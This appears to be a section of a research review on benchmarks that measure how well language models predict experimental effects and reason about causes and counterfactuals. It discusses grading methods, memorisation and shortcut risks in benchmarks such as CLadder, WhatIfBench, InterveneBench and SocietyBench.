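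Publication also affects which answers a benchmark counts as correct. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a large replication project across several fields. If a model predicts a published effect that later fails to replicate, the benchmark counts a wrong prediction about people as correct. Preregistered studies are less prone to this problem, so the results from Vivalt and from Ashokkumar and colleagues are more informative than accuracy on journal articles.

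Vivalt's baselines also show that GPT-6 Astra wasn't using the simplest version of the strategy, which is to always predict the average benefit. When Vivalt coded every outcome so that positive effects were good, that strategy gave a squared error of 0.035, compared with the model's 0.021. The model's predictions must therefore have reflected some information about which interventions work better or which outcomes are harder to change.

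Selection may still have made the questions easier. Claude Opus 5 wrote 14,103 questions from the registered plans, and only about a tenth made the main sample. Most of the rest had no clear match in the published papers. If researchers left outcomes that moved in unexpected ways out of their papers, the remaining questions would be easier than those facing someone planning a trial.

### What a model could learn from past experiments

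Every correct forecast of an experiment answers an interventional question, but a model can make one without working out how the intervention acts on people. It can take the causal knowledge from reports of past trials, in which researchers have already measured the effects of similar interventions. If it has read that small payments usually raise vaccination by a few percentage points, it only has to recognise that the next trial also tests a small payment.

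Such knowledge could explain much of the success with familiar interventions, but it should help less when a detail changes the expected result. Li and Ji tested this by rewriting three of the climate messages to remove or reverse their persuasive force. GPT-4o mini's predictions about beliefs and policy support generally moved in the expected direction, but its predictions about action, measured by a task in which people could work to have trees planted, did not. For the message about scientific agreement, removing the persuasive content raised the predicted effect on action by 3.5 points, and reversing it lowered the predicted effect by only 1.3 points.

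The model seems to have inferred behaviour from attitudes. Among the real participants, belief in climate change and willingness to do the task were barely correlated (0.11). In the simulation the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 with the prompt about values and norms. That prompt gave the best estimates of the effects overall, so a model's reasoning can improve its predictions even when it greatly overstates the link between attitudes and behaviour.

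A general pattern is also less helpful for predicting who will respond most. *The AI interviewer*, a study of AI-led questioning, reports that GPT-4 reproduced 76% of main effects in an earlier version of the large psychology replication, but only 47% of interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Zhu and colleagues checked 108 combinations of an intervention and a personal characteristic. Human participants showed significant differences in six of them. GPT-4o found none of those six, and found eleven that the participants did not show. But at the usual 5% threshold, about five of the 108 would be significant by chance, so the six human differences may not be real.

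All of these failures involve older models, and none of the tests shows how GPT-6 Astra reaches its forecasts. Vivalt prompted models to start from comparable studies in the literature, and accuracy hardly changed. The models may already have been doing this, or the comparison may not have improved their forecasts.

A useful baseline would be a program that finds the most similar past trials and averages their effects. Vivalt did something similar for 20 kinds of development programme, predicting each study's result from other studies of the same intervention and outcome. The median error was 0.093 standard deviations, compared with 0.053 for GPT-6 Astra, but the studies were different and may have been harder to predict. Running the program on the same questions as the models would show how much the models add beyond recalling earlier experiments.

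## What-if answers judged as causal explanations

Some researchers grade the explanation a model gives for its answer to a what-if question, for two reasons. First, many what-if questions have no measured result to compare the answer with, such as a randomized trial would provide. Nobody can measure what life would be like if smartphones had never caught on, and several different answers could be reasonable. Second, a model can predict a number correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a cash payment will raise vaccination by four points, but its explanation is that people can't afford the bus fare to the clinic. If the payment really works by getting people to stop putting it off, an official who offers free bus tickets instead may achieve nothing.

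### Puzzles that supply every fact

Researchers first tested causal reasoning mostly with closed puzzles, which have one correct answer. Zhijing Jin and colleagues released the best-known set, CLadder, in 2023. A program writes each puzzle by choosing a causal structure, some probabilities and a short story, then uses the formal rules of causal inference to work out whether the answer is yes or no. A puzzle in this style might state that a weak economy makes both rate cuts and recessions more likely, list the probabilities, and ask whether a cut raises the chance of a recession. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) explains that CLadder measures only formal reasoning, because the question supplies the structure and the numbers.

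Models now do well on these puzzles. *CRAwDAD* (2025) reported 92% for DeepSeek-R1 on a sample of 100. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new puzzles. GPT-4 got 71% right, while GPT-5.5 got 81% without reasoning and 95% with medium reasoning.

A random forest, a much simpler program that combines many simple decision rules, got 87% using only surface features such as the length of the question, a few of the numbers and the presence of certain words. In many puzzles about the effect of an action, comparing the first two probabilities gives the answer. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in its own puzzle generator. Before filtering, 57.9% of the interventional and counterfactual puzzles could be solved with a simpler kind of calculation. For example, if nothing affects both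 the rate cut and the recession, the solver has nothing to adjust for.

Clarke and colleagues also deleted the causal structure and background conditions from the CLadder puzzles, and five models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they deleted some or all of the probabilities, which made the puzzles unanswerable, the models still beat chance by 11 to 21 points. The researchers conclude that models have probably learned the generator's patterns from the many copies of CLadder online. That may partly explain the scores, but reasoning raised GPT-5.5's score by 13 points, and a memorised shortcut should need little reasoning.

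Clarke and colleagues' other evidence is that leading models fell to about 50%, or chance, on a similar set called CounterBench. But *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports 77% to 86% for six models on CounterBench, including 84% for GPT-5.5. Clarke and colleagues report 50% for GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning. They asked for one-word answers, which may account for some of the difference. Until someone explains the rest, neither figure is good evidence of whether the skill carries over.

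In Corr2Cause, another set of puzzles, the model is told which variables are correlated and must judge whether a proposed causal relationship follows. Suppose wet grass is correlated with both rain and a sprinkler, but rain and the sprinkler are unrelated. If there are no hidden causes, both must cause wet grass, since any other arrangement would make rain and the sprinkler correlated. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) reports that GPT-4 judged 65% of the proposals correctly. That is worse than always answering no, which would score about 85% because only about 15% of the proposals are valid. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, got 90% with one prompt and 95% when four prompts took it through a standard algorithm.

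These scores are weak evidence of how well models answer open questions, because the puzzle writer has already decided which causes matter. A model asked about a world without smartphones has to identify those causes itself. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) makes a similar point about CRASS, a set of short counterfactual questions that advanced models answer very well. Each question typically removes one premise and asks for the result, while real cases can involve many interacting events and unobserved factors.

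### Turning an answer into a graph

Wang, Du and colleagues built WhatIfBench to test models on open questions. It is unrelated to the time-series benchmark with almost the same name. Its 220 questions come from public sources such as the website *xkcd What If* and a forum for alternate history. Of these, 113 are about science and technology, 79 about history and society, and 28 about both. Six models answered in ordinary prose, without search and with at most 4,096 tokens per answer. The researchers report no reasoning settings, and all six models are older than the strongest ones of December 2026.

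GPT-5.4 then grades each answer in two ways. For the first grade, it splits the answer into short claims about events, states and mechanisms, and links them, labelling each link as a cause, a contrast, a sequence in time or added detail. It accepts a causal link only if the answer clearly states both claims and the connection between them. The link score is the percentage of causal links accepted.

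For the second grade, GPT-5.4 scores the answer from 1 to 10 on several criteria written for that question, such as whether it covers the main mechanisms and admits uncertainty. The final score is the average of the two grades, each out of 100.

The researchers also labelled the faults in every answer with a final score below 60. The last three columns of the table give the percentage of these answers that had each fault.

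| Model | Link score | Criteria score | Final score | Missing links | Drift from premise | Disconnected chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 | 49% | 15% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 59.1 | 61% | 30% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 62% | 39% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.8 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 70% | 36% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Max | 58.1 | 46.5 | 52.3 | 60% | 39% | 55% |
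| GLM 5.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 52.0 | 67% | 39% | 49% |

An answer about a world without smartphones has a missing link if it predicts higher voter turnout without explaining how the absence of smartphones would cause it. It drifts from the premise if it later includes people ordering taxis through an app. Its causal chains are disconnected if it brings up slower mobile internet but never gives any consequence of it.

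The percentages cover only answers that scored below 60, so they do not show how often models make these mistakes overall. The labels also come partly from the same grades that marked these answers as weak, so it is unsurprising that many of them have missing links.

### Women combat pilots in the Second World War

One WhatIfBench question asks what would have happened if the US had had women combat pilots in the Second World War. The answer that Wang, Du and colleagues publish predicts a modest military benefit and a much larger social effect. It starts from the Women Airforce Service Pilots, who ferried and tested aircraft but were barred from combat. A simplified graph of the answer would include these links:

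| If this happens | then this follows |
|---|---|
| Some of these pilots train for combat | Women fly patrols, and eventually fighters or bombers |
| Women join combat units | More pilots are available, and more men can take other combat roles |
| Women fly in combat and perform well | The belief that combat is for men comes under challenge much earlier |
| Women die in combat | Americans confront questions about women's citizenship decades earlier |
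| Women have combat records after the war | It becomes harder to dismantle women's military roles |

The answer states all five links plainly, so they would probably all pass. The check does not cover whether the links are true, and the last one is doubtful because the Soviet Union had women combat pilots and still sent most of them home after the war.

The answer scored 3, 5, 6, 6 and 5 on the question's five criteria, for a criteria score of 50. It received the 3 because it did not describe an earlier change in American society that would have led the military to accept women in combat. It also lost marks for not explaining how women would have been recruited, ranked and assigned to units, and for not comparing them with the Soviet pilots.

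It is reasonable to expect these things from a historian, but the prompt was only a "what if" question and didn't include the criteria. A reader could fairly take the policy change as given and ask what followed from it. The criteria score therefore partly measures whether a model guesses how much background the graders expect.

### Designing a study of a policy

Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *InterveneBench*, ask models to propose ways to measure a policy's effect without a randomized trial. Each of the 744 tasks comes from a published study and describes a policy and its setting. In one task, about the effects of a first diagnosis of high blood pressure, a good design compares people whose readings were just above the threshold for diagnosis with people just below it. The two groups should be alike in almost everything else, so the design deals with confounding.

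InterveneBench is mainly a test of research design. A grader compares the proposal with the published design and gives up to 45 points. Thirty are for the method, the definition of the policy and the choice of groups to compare, and ten are for the other variables. Only five are for reasoning and explanation, including three for predicting the direction of the effect and the mechanism behind it.

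GPT-5.1 scored highest of the twelve models working alone, with 58% of the points on 74 papers published in 2025. It chose the published method 49% of the time. Of the 74 papers, 42 used the same method, difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over time. A model that always named it would have been right 57% of the time, more often than any of the twelve. A different but valid method gets no points, so some of the choices marked wrong may have been valid.

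GPT-5.1 scored 75% on the 670 older papers, and Shi and colleagues suspect that it had memorized them. Memorization may well have helped, but the model's score for choosing the method was 53% on these papers, only slightly higher than on the newer ones. Most of the difference between older and newer papers came from other parts of the design, such as the outcome to measure and the variables to control for.

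### How reliable the grades are

Shi and colleagues had AI agents extract the reference designs from the papers, and four people with graduate training in economics and public policy reviewed the designs. Gemini 3 Pro did the grading. To check the grader, experts reworded the reference answers for 5% of the test set, or about four studies. The scores stayed stable, but this sample is too small to show how often the grader makes mistakes.

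Wang, Du and colleagues did more to check GPT-5.4's grades against people's. On WhatIfBench's final score, human graders' marks correlated at 0.94 with one another and at 0.83 with GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4's marks differed from a person's by about six points on average, compared with four between two people. Random errors of that size mostly cancel out over 220 questions, but they make the grade on a single answer imprecise.

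Another concern with the link score is that GPT-5.4 checks links it drew itself. When people audited a sample of the graphs, they accepted 89% to 92% of the links. In the main test, the checking step rejected 34% to 46% of the causal links, depending on the model. The checker is instructed to say no by default, and it may reject many links that an ordinary reader would accept. A link score of 66 therefore doesn't mean that a third of the model's causal claims are bad.

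GPT-5.4 comes from the same company as the winner, GPT-5.5, so the researchers repeated the grading with Claude Sonnet 5. The ranking stayed the same, and GPT-5.5's score rose from 64.6 to 65.1.

Longer answers did not score better. GPT-5.5 got 64.6 with the normal prompt, 65.2 when asked for long answers and 65.6 when asked for short ones. Answers that only restated the question got 6. Nobody tested the effect of fluency separately, although graders are instructed not to reward it. Researchers could test it by rewriting the answers in clumsy prose and regrading them.

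The way an answer sets out its reasoning seems to affect its link score. A prompt that told GPT-5.5 to reason about causes step by step raised its link score on history and society questions from 57 to 68, a bigger change than the 8-point range across all six models on those questions. The same prompt lowered its link score on science and technology questions from 73 to 64. Small differences between models may therefore reflect their writing habits as much as their grasp of causes.

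### Real events in disguise

In *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) test forecasting on five real events, including the US tariff increases and the dispute over banning TikTok, with every name replaced and every date shifted by up to 180 days. They call these "counterfactual social worlds", but the course of events is unchanged, so the worlds are not counterfactual in the usual sense. A model reads the disguised story up to some date, then gives probabilities for what happens next and predicts when. It does not have to work out the effect of an intervention, and nobody grades its explanation.

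Disguising the events is meant to stop models from remembering what happened. Restoring the real names and dates raised the average score for probabilities by only one point out of 100. Either memory gives models little help with these questions, or they recognise the events despite the disguise. The researchers had three models try to identify each event and revised the text when a model came close, but an event such as a large country raising tariffs on its trading partners is hard to disguise.

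GPT-5.5 came first of six models with 75 out of 100, where forecasting 50% every time scores 50. The models had a fixed reasoning budget and no search. The score for probabilities uses the average distance between forecast and outcome, unsquared, which rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% scores 58 on average, while one who claims certainty scores 70. The researchers' name for this part of the test, "calibration", is therefore misleading. The order of the models stayed the same under the Brier score.

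### Explanations and probabilities

Grading an agent's explanation can reveal mistakes that can't be seen from its probability alone. In the Nigerian strike case, the agent dropped the conditions on the union's threat. A grader could have seen this by comparing its final argument with its notes, but not from its forecast of 72%. An explanation also helps a reader decide which claim to check next. It may not be the real reason for the model's answer, but a reader can still judge whether it is a good reason.

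WhatIfBench's grades cannot show that a model is wrong about the world, whereas a scored probability can, even if the model argues well. One answer could argue that women pilots would have shortened the war by a year and another that they would have made no difference, and both could get full marks for their causal links. The criteria might penalise the bolder claim, but only because the people who wrote them found it implausible.

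Simulated worlds would allow researchers to grade both the forecast and the explanation. In the epidemic from ForecastBench-Sim, a model could answer that vaccinating a quarter of the population would not stop the outbreak, because new infections would still outnumber recoveries. A grader could check both the forecast and the reason against the simulator. If the forecast was right but the explanation was that the vaccine sped up recovery, the model would lose marks for the explanation.
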